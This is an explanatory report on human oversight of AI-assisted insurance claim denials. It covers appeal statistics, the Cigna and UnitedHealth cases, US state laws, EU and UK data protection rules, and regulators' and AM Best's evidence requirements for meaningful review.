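The patients who appeal are also not typical. Patients are more likely to appeal, and to win, if their doctor is sure that the insurer made a mistake and is willing to do the paperwork. So the error rate is probably lower among those who don't appeal, although some of them may be too ill to do so.

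A reversal doesn't always correct a mistake, either. The doctor's office may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal, in which case the refusal was reasonable on the original file. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, complained that the inspector general had disregarded such cases. A Medicare Advantage insurer may also concede an appeal to protect its plan's official quality rating. If it upholds the refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the rating. KFF notes that an insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to do this. An appeal can also leave a mistake in place, as when Cigna's second doctor upheld the refusal of the vitamin D test.

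A random sample avoids most of these problems. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, experts examined 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

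These numbers are consistent if people with good cases appeal far more often. Of 1,000 refusals, 130 would be wrong. Patients would appeal 75, and insurers would reverse about 60. If all 60 were among the wrong refusals, 46% of the wrongly refused patients would have appealed, compared with under 2% of the others. The success rate on appeal would be about six times the actual error rate, and 70 wrong refusals would still stand.

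Politicians have sometimes skipped this step. After the reports about Cigna, congressional committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to the company, noting that about 80% of appeals in Medicare Advantage succeed. According to ProPublica, she suggested that if Cigna's figures were similar, its customers were paying for care the company should have covered. Some surely were, but the 80% figure doesn't show how many.

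A falling reversal rate would not be a reliable sign of improvement either. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal. The group's stated aim was to make the right decision earlier. But if an insurer took extra care only with patients who were likely to appeal, its appeals and reversals would both fall, while other patients would be as likely as before to be wrongly refused.

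An insurer could repeat the inspector general's exercise by reviewing 250 randomly chosen refusals for 45 minutes each. This would take about 31 reviewer-days and cost about $12,500 at the example insurer's rates. Doctors would cost more, and they should be independent of the people who made the original decisions.

### What the cases share and where they differ

Outsiders exposed the problems in every case, partly because the organisations measured speed or savings more closely than accuracy. Cigna, for example, sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx claims they had cleared. A doctor who stopped to read the files would have looked slow on that scorecard, and any claims the doctor then approved would have cost the company money.

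The person affected had to find the mistake, usually without knowing how the organisation had made the decision. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's signature, but he could not tell from it whether the doctor had considered his claim or just clicked through it as one of 50. He needed two appeals even though he was a doctor himself.

The strength of the evidence varies widely. Michigan admitted most of its errors after checking them. The 1.2-second figure comes from Cigna's own records, but nobody has published an error rate for its refusals. At UnitedHealth, even the algorithm's role is disputed, and the Senate's documents contain more about incentives than about what reviewers did with each file.

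The harm differed too. PxDx left patients with bills of a few hundred dollars. Even patients who eventually got post-acute care after a refusal waited five to six days longer on average, and Michigan took money from people who had lost their jobs. A brief review might be defensible for decisions like those made with PxDx if the insurer audited the results, but not for the other two kinds.

None of the systems was generative AI, so these failures can happen without it. A more accurate model wouldn't by itself give reviewers more time or a reason to disagree. Newer AI could make the mistakes that a cursory review misses harder to correct. Cigna's list treats all claims with the same codes alike, so the company can correct one entry and look up every refusal it caused. A language model that reads whole files may make a different mistake in each, so someone would have to check them one by one.

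## When does the law require a person to decide?

Many US states already required a doctor to review refusals on medical grounds when Cigna's doctors were signing them in batches of 50. A law that only requires a person to be involved may therefore change little. Newer US laws and Europe's data protection rules vary in how much they specify about the reviewer's work. One way to compare them is to ask whether an insurer would comply if its reviewer approved every AI-drafted refusal after ten seconds.

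### The US state laws

Since 2024, at least 13 states have passed laws that bar health insurers from leaving denials on medical grounds to software. California and Illinois passed theirs in 2024, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) together describe seven more passed in 2026 by Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Minnesota, Utah and Washington. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027, and the other ten are already in force.

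Other counts differ because they use other definitions. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* includes an Illinois law about reducing payments. Arkansas has a law that never mentions AI but in effect prevents AI from refusing a request alone, according to Holland & Knight's *state ai health tracker*. Counting it would bring the total to 14. Connecticut announced rules in September 2026, but they cover only state employees' health plans. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reports that the state's comptroller wants legislators to extend them to all state-regulated plans.

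The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) sets out the required review in unusual detail. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do so, after "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. California had already reserved these decisions for clinicians, so the list of what they must consider is the more important change. It rules out approving a denial in ten seconds, because nobody can read a medical history in that time. Washington's law has the same list and also requires insurers to report each year what percentage of their prior authorisation denials were aided by AI.

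California's law is less clear about approvals, but it probably allows automatic ones. It lets a health plan's ordinary staff approve requests and restricts only who may deny or modify them. However, one sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which could be read to include approvals.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. A director who has read only the AI's draft has relied solely on it, so the ten-second approval doesn't meet this standard either. The law doesn't mention AI, although the legislature first considered a flat ban on using it for such denials. The final wording may work better because it also covers a lookup list like Cigna's and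 avoids disputes over what counts as AI. Utah's new law uses similar language.

Texas has the strictest wording. *S.B. No. 815* bars insurers' reviewing agents from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". If software drafts a refusal and a person approves it in ten seconds, it is hard to argue that the software didn't partly make the decision. It is less clear how much help from software a careful reviewer may accept. An earlier draft also banned systems from suggesting or assisting with a refusal. Legislators dropped those words, which suggests that they meant to allow recommendations that a clinician then examines. The law exempts administrative support and fraud detection.

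A reviewer's ten-second approval of an AI-drafted denial is most likely to satisfy the law in states that only prohibit AI from being the sole basis for a denial. Nebraska and Iowa both use this test, though Iowa also requires a qualified reviewer or a clinical peer (a clinician with relevant training) to make the denial, and expressly allows AI to do the initial review. In these states, the insurer can point to a qualified person who formally made the decision. The patient can argue that AI was still the sole basis if the reviewer read only its draft, but would have to prove that the reviewer read nothing else.

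Under Maryland's current law, as reprinted in a 2026 General Assembly bill, an AI tool "may not deny, delay, or modify health care services". This sentence is broader than a ban on denials, but it doesn't describe what a human reviewer has to do.

The last column of the table gives interpretations of the rules, not court decisions. The table includes some federal and European rules and a failed Florida bill, which the following sections explain.

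| Rule | What a person must do | Would a ten-second approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, Washington | A clinician considers the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the circumstances | No |
| Arizona, Utah | A reviewer uses independent medical judgment (in Arizona, the medical director) | No |
| Texas | Make the refusal without software making any part of it | Probably not |
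| Maryland | Make the refusal, since AI may not | Unclear |
| Nebraska, Iowa | Ensure that AI isn't the sole basis | Possibly |
| Medicare Advantage | A health professional reviews the refusal, and the decision reflects the individual patient | Probably not |
| Florida's failed bill | Analyse the claim independently of the AI | No |
| EU and UK data protection law | Have a real influence on the decision | No, but the refusal may still be legal |

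None of these rules sets a minimum review time. That is reasonable, since a reviewer can sometimes confirm a correct refusal in a minute, but it means regulators have to work out afterwards what the reviewer read.

KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that almost all the state laws focus on decisions about medical necessity, and don't necessarily apply when an insurer refuses a claim because the policy excludes that kind of care. An insurer short of clinicians could therefore let software issue refusals for exclusions or missing documents, as long as it can keep these refusals separate from medical judgments.

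A larger gap comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employers' benefit plans. Most Americans with health insurance through work are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself. ERISA exempts those plans from most state insurance laws and probably from these AI laws too. It requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the government hasn't explained what that means for AI. The Department of Labor sued a large claims administrator for refusing claims in bulk without assessing each one, and the settlement created a fund to compensate patients. Amy Monahan, a law professor, argues in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (2026) that ERISA's weak remedies and its override of state law leave many patients with little chance of getting the coverage they are owed.

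### Medicare Advantage and WISeR

Medicare Advantage plans mostly follow federal rules instead of state insurance laws. Regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 prohibit the plans from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A health professional must also review every denial based on medical necessity.

Together these rules make the ten-second approval risky. If the software only compared the patient with similar patients and the reviewer never opened the file, nobody considered the individual patient. An insurer whose AI had used the patient's own records would have a better defence, though it would still have to argue that ten seconds counts as a review. Medicaid managed care rules are looser. They require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny care, and don't address AI.

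In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, few services used to need prior authorisation. That changed for some patients in January 2026, when the federal agency that runs Medicare began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to assess requests for a short list of services that the agency considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse a request.

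The quality of that final step is especially important in WISeR because the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. If a company's share is 10% and a procedure costs $5,000, a refusal earns the company $500. That easily covers a 45-minute review at $50, but the company loses the $500 whenever a reviewer decides that the AI was wrong. The agency adjusts payments for quality, which reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Three of the six states have laws on AI refusals, but those laws regulate insurers and their agents, not a federal programme.

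### Home and motor claims

None of the 13 state laws covers a refused claim for a roof or a car. Florida came close to passing one that would have. The Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026) explains that House Bill 527 would have applied to most insurers, including those that cover injuries at work. Before an insurer could refuse a claim or reduce a payment, someone with legal authority to adjust claims would have had to analyse the claim independently of any AI, check the AI's output for accuracy, and conclude that the policy didn't require payment. The insurer would also have had to record who made the decision, when, and on what basis. Insurers could still have approved claims automatically and used AI to recommend refusals.

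A ten-second approval would clearly have broken this rule, but the fines for workers' compensation insurers were small. They couldn't exceed $100,000 for all wilful violations arising from the same action. The example insurer spends $8,000 a day on high-tier reviews, so skipping them for 13 working days would save it more than that. Other insurers would have faced the penalties already in Florida's insurance code, which include licence suspension.

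The Florida House approved the bill in early March 2026, but it died in a Senate committee on 13 March (Florida Senate, 2026). The idea also has support from Governor Ron DeSantis, who had proposed limits on AI in insurance claims.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers home and motor claims because it regulates decisions about people, whatever kind of policy they hold. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused claim probably qualifies because it determines what the insurer owes under a contract.

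The right has three exceptions. An insurer may automate a decision if this is necessary for its contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to health data. An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene. Like an appeal, this review happens after the refusal and only if the person requests it, and few people file appeals.

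Germany has used the exception for national law to make a rule similar to the US state laws. Its data protection act lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if the decision grants what the customer asked for. The act therefore permits straight-through payment, but an insurer needs another legal justification to refuse a claim automatically.

Article 22 doesn't define "solely". Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a token human review doesn't stop a decision from counting as automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely approves what the software produces, the decision is still automated. The insurer can still defend such a refusal in the EU under one of the exceptions, but it has to provide the safeguards required for automated decisions. In California, the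 refusal itself would be unlawful.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that uses the score "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. If producing the score had not counted as a decision, neither company would have been responsible under Article 22, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could say that a person had made the decision.

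The same reasoning could apply to a software company that sells fraud scores to insurers. If claims handlers refuse nearly every claim with a high score, the score may count as the decision, even though a person signs each letter.

However, the share of scores or recommendations that people follow is a poor measure of how much they think for themselves. Suppose 5% of the refusals an AI proposes are wrong, and careful reviewers catch 70% of those mistakes without introducing any of their own. They will approve 96.5% of the refusals, while reviewers who never open a file will approve 100%. A court would consider both rates "almost every case". To tell the two groups apart, the court would need to know what the reviewers looked at and whether they corrected known mistakes.

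### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

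The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already described such involvement in its guidance on AI. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the AI's recommendation, consider all the available data, and have the authority and competence to go against it, so a ten-second approval wouldn't be enough.

For a home or motor claim without sensitive data, failing the test has limited consequences. The Act generally allows an insurer to refuse such claims automatically if it informs customers and lets them make their case, contest the decision and get human intervention. An insurer therefore gains almost nothing by employing people to approve refusals without properly considering them. It would do better to admit that the decision is automated and spend the money on reviewers for customers who object.

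Health, travel and injury claims are different because they usually involve medical information. The Act generally forbids solely automated decisions that use this information unless the person explicitly consents or the insurer meets a narrow set of legal conditions. Refusing one of these claims may therefore be unlawful if the human review was not meaningful.

### What these duties do to tiers and staffing

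Rules that restrict only refusals encourage insurers to build software that either approves a claim or sends it to a person. The example insurer's design is similar, since it puts every proposed adverse decision in the high tier. The number of refusals then determines how many reviewers the law requires.

Suppose a health insurer refuses 12% of its requests, the rate KFF found for standard requests in Medicare Advantage. The table compares 45-minute reviews with 10-second approvals, using the square-root staffing rule (*b* = 1) from the section on queues.

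| Requests a day | Refusals a day | Reviewers on duty for 45-minute reviews | Total work at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 240 | 36 | 40 minutes |
| 20,000 | 2,400 | 318 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 200,000 | 24,000 | 3,055 | 67 hours |

At the smallest volume, one person could approve all the refusals in a morning, while proper review takes 36 people and costs $14,400 a day. At the largest, rushed approval takes about a dozen people and proper review takes more than 3,000. Larger insurers therefore have more incentive to exploit a vague law, since the money they can save by rushing reviews grows almost in proportion to their volume.

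Rules about who must review claims raise costs, mostly for small insurers. If refusals had to go to clinicians in the right specialty and were divided equally among five specialties, the insurer with 2,000 requests a day would need 45 reviewers instead of 36, an increase of 25%. The insurer with 200,000 would need about 2% more, because each of its specialist teams would be large enough to handle busy days. Small insurers could avoid much of this increase by sharing an outside panel of specialists.

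A real duty to review also makes refusing claims more expensive. If each review costs $50, an insurer loses money by refusing a $40 claim, even when the refusal is correct. If the reviewer is a doctor who costs $1,200 a day, the review costs $150. Insurers therefore have a reason to pay small claims without question, as Cigna often did before it adopted its list. Patients gain from that, but all policyholders pay, through their premiums, for the unnecessary treatments that the insurer no longer challenges.

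Insurers can also avoid the duty by reducing payments instead of refusing them. Downcoding means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed, such as a short appointment instead of a long one. Indiana's 2026 law requires a person to check the patient's medical record before an insurer downcodes a claim on medical grounds solely because of an automated tool, according to Mondaq's *state legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*. From 2028, Illinois will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision. These laws, along with California's ban on software that modifies or delays care, support putting large underpayments in the same tier as refusals.

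These laws don't require a person to review any individual approval, so the insurer still needs its random audits. A legal minimum for reviewing refusals could even lead managers to cut audits if they budget only for the required reviews.

### Arguments for and against

Doctors' organisations have been among the main supporters of these laws. The California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024), about the bill that became California's law, calls AI a useful tool that "should not be the final say". The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) presents the Texas law as a way to stop insurers from using AI to refuse medically necessary care. Patients who have sued insurers argue that nobody assessed their individual cases and that they couldn't find out how the algorithm worked.

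The doctors' argument is sound for treatment decisions, where a mistake can do harm that a later appeal can't repair, although doctors also earn more when insurers refuse less. On the earlier assumptions, the argument holds as long as reviewers catch at least about one in eight wrongful refusals, which reviewers who never open the file are unlikely to do.

AIF, a lobby group for Florida businesses, opposed House Bill 527 in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026). It said new requirements for documents, disclosures and manual reviews would reduce the efficiency that AI is supposed to bring, slow down claims and raise costs.

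The point about cost is right, as the staffing figures show. The point about speed is weaker, because the bill did not apply to approvals, and most customers with valid claims would have been paid as quickly as before. The bill could have slowed some correct payments if the insurer moved staff from payments to refusals, but that depends on how many people the insurer employs.

The objection is also hard to reconcile with what insurers say they already do. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS told Senate investigators that only people issue final refusals, and many health insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials. For an insurer whose staff already review denials carefully, a law like California's adds some paperwork but requires few extra staff. The law is expensive mainly for insurers whose reviews are too short to comply with it.

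A better objection is that these laws regulate who decides much more than whether the decisions are right. An insurer can have a qualified doctor spend 20 minutes on every file and still refuse too much care, because its criteria are too strict or its doctors rarely disagree with the AI. California and Maryland partly address this by requiring insurers to review their tools' performance, at least quarterly in Maryland. These reviews seem at least as valuable as the rule on who decides, provided the insurer measures wrongful refusals and not just speed.

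### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's administration regards differing state AI laws as a threat to US competitiveness. After Republicans in Congress failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, Trump signed an executive order that December. In it, he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal grants, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws by 11 March 2026. By mid-2026 the department still hadn't published its evaluation.

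An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to block it or Congress to override it. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general law on AI discrimination, and a federal court suspended enforcement. Colorado then replaced that law with a narrower one that exempts most of what health insurers do, but it also passed its separate law on AI refusals. The lawsuit concerned whether the state could make companies prevent discrimination by algorithms, so it gives little indication of how a court would treat a rule requiring a doctor to decide.

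The administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection laws in place. It is unclear which group the health insurance laws would fall into, because they mention AI but many of them amend older rules on how insurers review care. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would override state laws on how companies develop AI models, but it probably wouldn't affect laws on how insurers use them. Levy (2026) reported in June, in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, that members of both parties had strongly criticized the draft. None of these efforts had overturned a state law on insurance refusals by then.

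Arizona's approach would be the hardest for a federal ban on state AI laws to override, because it requires a medical director's independent judgment and never mentions software. Such a ban might cancel a rule that bars software from refusing care. It would make little difference to most people with insurance through work, because ERISA already keeps these state protections from applying to them.

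## What evidence of human oversight do regulators and rating agencies look for?

Compliance with most of the laws on refusals depends on what the reviewer read before signing, which nobody can tell from the letter a patient receives. US state insurance departments have to find out by examining records and questioning insurers. Until recently, they had no standard questions about AI.

### From a bulletin to a questionnaire

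The NAIC, the state regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* notes that the bulletin has no authority. It is a template that each state can issue under its own laws, and Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut and Delaware are among the states that have done so (NAIC, 2026).

The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) applies existing law, including the rules on unfair claims practices, to decisions that insurers make with AI. The department expects each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI, run by senior managers who answer to the board. Insurers based in the state must also file an annual certification about their use of AI.

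Under the bulletin, insurers set their controls in proportion to their own assessment of the risk to consumers. One of the five factors they should consider is how much people are involved in the final decision. This is sensible if those people review claims effectively. But an insurer whose doctors approve refusals in ten seconds can also cite their involvement to justify weaker controls on the software. Ben Green described this problem with rules on human oversight.

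The bulletin described what regulators might ask insurers for, and in 2025 regulators began drafting a questionnaire. The NAIC discussed a second version that December and hoped to pilot a third in early 2026 (NAIC, 2025). The pilot started in March in 12 states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them separately. During the pilot, regulators renamed the questionnaire the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

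The working group planned to take comments on version 5.0 throughout September 2026, publish version 6.0 in October, and consider version 7.0 for adoption at its national meeting in November. It is unclear whether the group kept to that schedule.

In November, California's insurance department asked insurers for information on their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

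### Four questions about people

Version 5.0 has four exhibits. Exhibit A gives the number of AI systems and models in each area of the insurer's business, including claims and prior authorisation. Exhibit B covers how the insurer governs its AI, Exhibit C the details of high-risk models, and Exhibit D the data they use.

Question 2b in the narrative version of Exhibit B covers AI that directly affects consumers and is the most useful question about human review. Insurers should explain whether a human is in the loop, whether transactions are high-volume, how they find and resolve errors, and "whether there were any staffing reductions as part of the AI System implementation". This guidance was new in version 5.0, according to NAIC staff's summary of changes.

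It makes sense to ask about these things together, because if an insurer's volume has risen and its review staff has shrunk, each review has probably become shorter or the insurer reviews a smaller share of claims. But question 2b doesn't require any numbers, and the draft doesn't define "human in the loop" or "high volume". The table uses the example insurer's assumed figures to show how little an insurer could reveal while answering truthfully.

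| Question | A true but uninformative answer | The figures behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a human in the loop? | Yes, for every refusal and all larger payments | Nobody reviews 1,400 of the 2,000 daily claims before payment |
| Are transactions high-volume? | Yes | Reviewers check 600 claims a day before the decision, at an average of 19 minutes each |
| How does the insurer find and resolve errors? | Through reviews, audits and appeals | Auditors check 28 automatic payments a day, and nobody has measured the reviewers' catch rate |
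| Did the insurer cut staff? | No | It has 39 reviewers on duty, but this doesn't show how much work each had before |

The staffing question is the easiest to answer misleadingly. If the example insurer's claims grew by 20%, its reviews would take 39.6 reviewer-days of work each day, slightly more than its 39 reviewers can do. The insurer would have to shorten reviews, skip some or let the backlog grow, but it could truthfully report no staff cuts. Travelers would presumably have to report its smaller call centres even if the number of people deciding claims had not changed. An examiner would learn more from the average review time per claim before and after the insurer adopted AI.

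Some insurers may never see question 2b, because regulators can choose to send a checklist version of Exhibit B instead. The checklist covers staff training, vendors and consumer complaints, but not whether a person is in the loop or whether the insurer cut staff. In Exhibit C, insurers have to state when they last tested each high-risk model and whether it automates, augments or supports decisions, but not how long reviewers spend on its output or how often they change it.

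Complaints, which the checklist does cover, may also become harder to interpret. NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), the minutes of an August meeting, records a staff member saying that consumers increasingly use AI to write complaints, which can make it harder to identify the problem and verify the facts. A rise in complaints could therefore mean that an insurer is making more mistakes or just that complaining has become easier.

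### What counts as a risk

An important improvement in Version 5.0 over the bulletin is that regulators want to know each model's inherent risk, meaning its risk before any controls. A nurse's review is one of those controls, so an insurer can't use it to justify a low-risk rating for a model that proposes refusing claims.

However, the draft defines inherent risk as the risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting". The wording follows a handbook for financial examinations, where the main concern is whether the insurer can pay its debts. Wrongly refusing a claim usually saves the insurer money, so an insurer that applied this definition literally could call a model safe even if it proposed many wrongful refusals. The draft also drops an earlier definition of the degree of potential harm to consumers.

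The draft limits this problem by having insurers count models with a direct consumer impact separately from those with a material financial impact. Exhibit C also covers models that could lead to decisions that harm consumers and break insurance rules. But insurers set the criteria for high-risk models, so an examiner should read those criteria before relying on the list.

Software that summarizes claims could escape the closest attention. Support doesn't count as having a direct consumer impact, so an insurer that classifies its claim summaries as support can leave them out of the count of systems that have one.

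The other gap is systems that follow fixed rules. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that regulators broadened the pilot, and version 5.0 includes guidance on generalised linear models, a standard statistical method insurers use for pricing. But the draft counts a system as an AI model only if it learns from data. Cigna's list of accepted procedures didn't learn from data, so it probably wouldn't belong in Exhibit C, though Arizona's law would cover it.

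### The industry's objections

Trade groups for life, health, property, mutual and reinsurance companies objected to the pilot in a joint letter on 5 December 2025. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, they complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies and had no fixed duration. The pilot might begin before the final version was open for comment, and regulators could use the questionnaire in examinations of an insurer's finances, its treatment of customers, or both. The groups also worried that states could penalise companies for what they disclosed during the pilot.

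Regulators have since addressed several of these objections. They planned to end the pilot in September, surveyed the companies that took part, and scheduled two rounds of public comment before adoption. Under version 5.0, regulators use existing handbooks to decide which companies to question. An insurer can refer to answers it has already given another state, and a regulator can stop after Exhibit A if the company uses little AI. Under the draft, answers are also confidential as far as each state's law allows, and the governance questions create no new requirements.

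Regulators will use insurers' answers to identify risks and decide what to examine further, and they did not promise that the answers would have no consequences. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool* advises insurers to treat a request as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" and a chance to influence the rules.

The worry about penalties deserves more sympathy than the other worries. Suppose one insurer plants known errors in its reviewers' files and finds that they catch 60%, while another has never tested its reviewers. If regulators punish the first insurer for the 40% its reviewers missed, other insurers will learn not to test. Regulators can't offer immunity for unlawful refusals, but they could treat failing to test reviewers as worse than reporting a poor result.

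Confidentiality makes it easier for insurers to be frank but also keeps their answers from policyholders and researchers. The public learned how sharply UnitedHealthcare's refusals of post-acute care had risen only because Senate investigators obtained internal files. Publishing combined figures, such as the average review time across a state's insurers, would reveal much of the same information without naming individual insurers.

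### What AM Best wants to see

AM Best rates insurers' financial strength, so it has an obvious reason to care about AI that overpays, but wrongful refusals affect an insurer's finances mainly through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic gave the regulators the example of a claims tool that starts as an operational problem, becomes a regulatory one if the insurer treats customers inconsistently, and becomes a financial one if errors affect payments or the money set aside for claims.

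According to the NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic offered his presentation for discussion only and said that it created no formal framework for assessing AI governance. It did not change how AM Best rates insurers, so an insurer can't lose a rating for failing the tests he described, though an analyst might ask about them.

Imsirovic named five factors that call for stronger governance:

- the importance of the decision, for a customer or for the insurer's finances
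- how much the system can do without a person
- whether the insurer can explain its results
- how quickly it can change, for example when a vendor updates it
- how much the insurer depends on outside companies, and whether it can test or override what they supply

Allianz's Nemo rates low on the first two because it handles claims of at most AUD 500 and a person makes the decision. An AI that drafts refusals of hospital care rates much higher on the first, even if a doctor signs every refusal. Imsirovic put agents that route and pay claims in the most demanding group because they act autonomously and their decisions have important financial consequences.

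Imsirovic considers a review meaningful if the reviewer has enough information, time and authority, and a review can be useless if any one of these is missing. The Los Angeles court's attorneys had whole files and the authority to reject a request, but too little time. At UnitedHealth, it is unclear whether reviewers have enough authority, given the reported performance goals.

An insurer should also be able to produce a case in which a person challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. This is a useful first request because an insurer that can't find one has a serious problem, but almost any large insurer could. The example insurer's reviewers check about 150,000 claims a year before the decision. If the AI is wrong on 2% of middle-tier claims and 5% of high-tier ones, they encounter about 4,200 mistakes. If they corrected only 15 of these, the insurer would have 15 cases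 to show despite a catch rate below 0.4%.

Imsirovic's other suggestions are harder to satisfy with a few selected files. If monitoring shows that a model has become less accurate, he would check what the insurer did next, such as limiting the model's use or adding human review. In his view, a dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence. He would also ask whether the insurer retests a generative system when the vendor updates the underlying model.

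Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether insurers had started documenting their most consistent answer, that a human is in the loop. Imsirovic replied that most of it comes up in conversation and that he hadn't seen much documentation. This may be partly because AM Best has no official process for collecting it, so some companies may have documents he hasn't seen. But a written procedure wouldn't prove much, since two insurers can have the same policy and govern their AI very differently in practice, as Imsirovic said.

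He thinks insurers most need to improve how they organise work around AI. Typically a trial goes well, more people start using the tool, and the company realises only later that it hasn't adapted the surrounding process, including human review. Suppose the example insurer had first tried its AI on 200 claims a day, with five reviewers. If it then extended the system to all 2,000 claims without adding reviewers, they would have less than three minutes for each review instead of 19. This would weaken the reviews without anyone deciding to, and the written policy could stay the same.

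### Accuracy or a person to talk to?

At the committee meeting the day after Imsirovic's talk, Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, described a scenario in which a health insurer finds that an almost fully automated process is more accurate and produces better outcomes than its usual one. Most people he had discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement, even if the results were worse.

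Jim DeMarco of Microsoft, who advises insurers, replied at the meeting by describing a motor insurer that had moved its first reports of claims to AI. The system was responsive and reduced calls to staff, but 35% of customers immediately asked for a representative. DeMarco explained that people under stress want to talk to people. He also said Microsoft favours keeping humans in the loop for adverse decisions. Microsoft sells AI to insurers, so this advice doesn't obviously serve its interests, though a cautious position may also reassure regulators.

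Regulators need to decide whether they want human review to produce correct decisions or to let claimants be heard, because the evidence for each is different. For correct decisions, an examiner would have to test on claim files whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. For being heard, the examiner could check how long callers wait for a person and whether that person can reopen the claim. An insurer could pass either test and fail the other, for example by answering calls quickly while its reviewers approve every refusal.

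Yaworsky's scenario also suggests that human involvement is not valuable in every case. If reviewers make an accurate system worse, as the simulated reviewers in the salmon study did, a regulator who insists on them gives up correct decisions to gain trust. The public may want that, but regulators should measure how many correct decisions would be lost before they accept it.

### The power to stop the system

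Connecticut's latest proposal goes further than its bulletin and would also require insurers to have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

The second requirement is aimed at software that takes actions, which is still uncommon in high-stakes insurance work. Imsirovic said most of the AI agents he sees answer common questions or help with research. But he cited a study of more than 177,000 developer-built tools for agents, by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. In that study, the number of servers that let agents make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

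Someone has to notice a problem before they can stop it. If the example insurer's payment agent began making a new kind of mistake, random audits of 2% of payments would miss about 50 wrong payments, on average, before an auditor opened one, and more if auditors didn't recognise the mistake the first time. Software can catch some errors faster by blocking any payment above a set amount, or by pausing the system when the day's total is unusually high. Neither limit would catch an agent that underpays each claim by a little.

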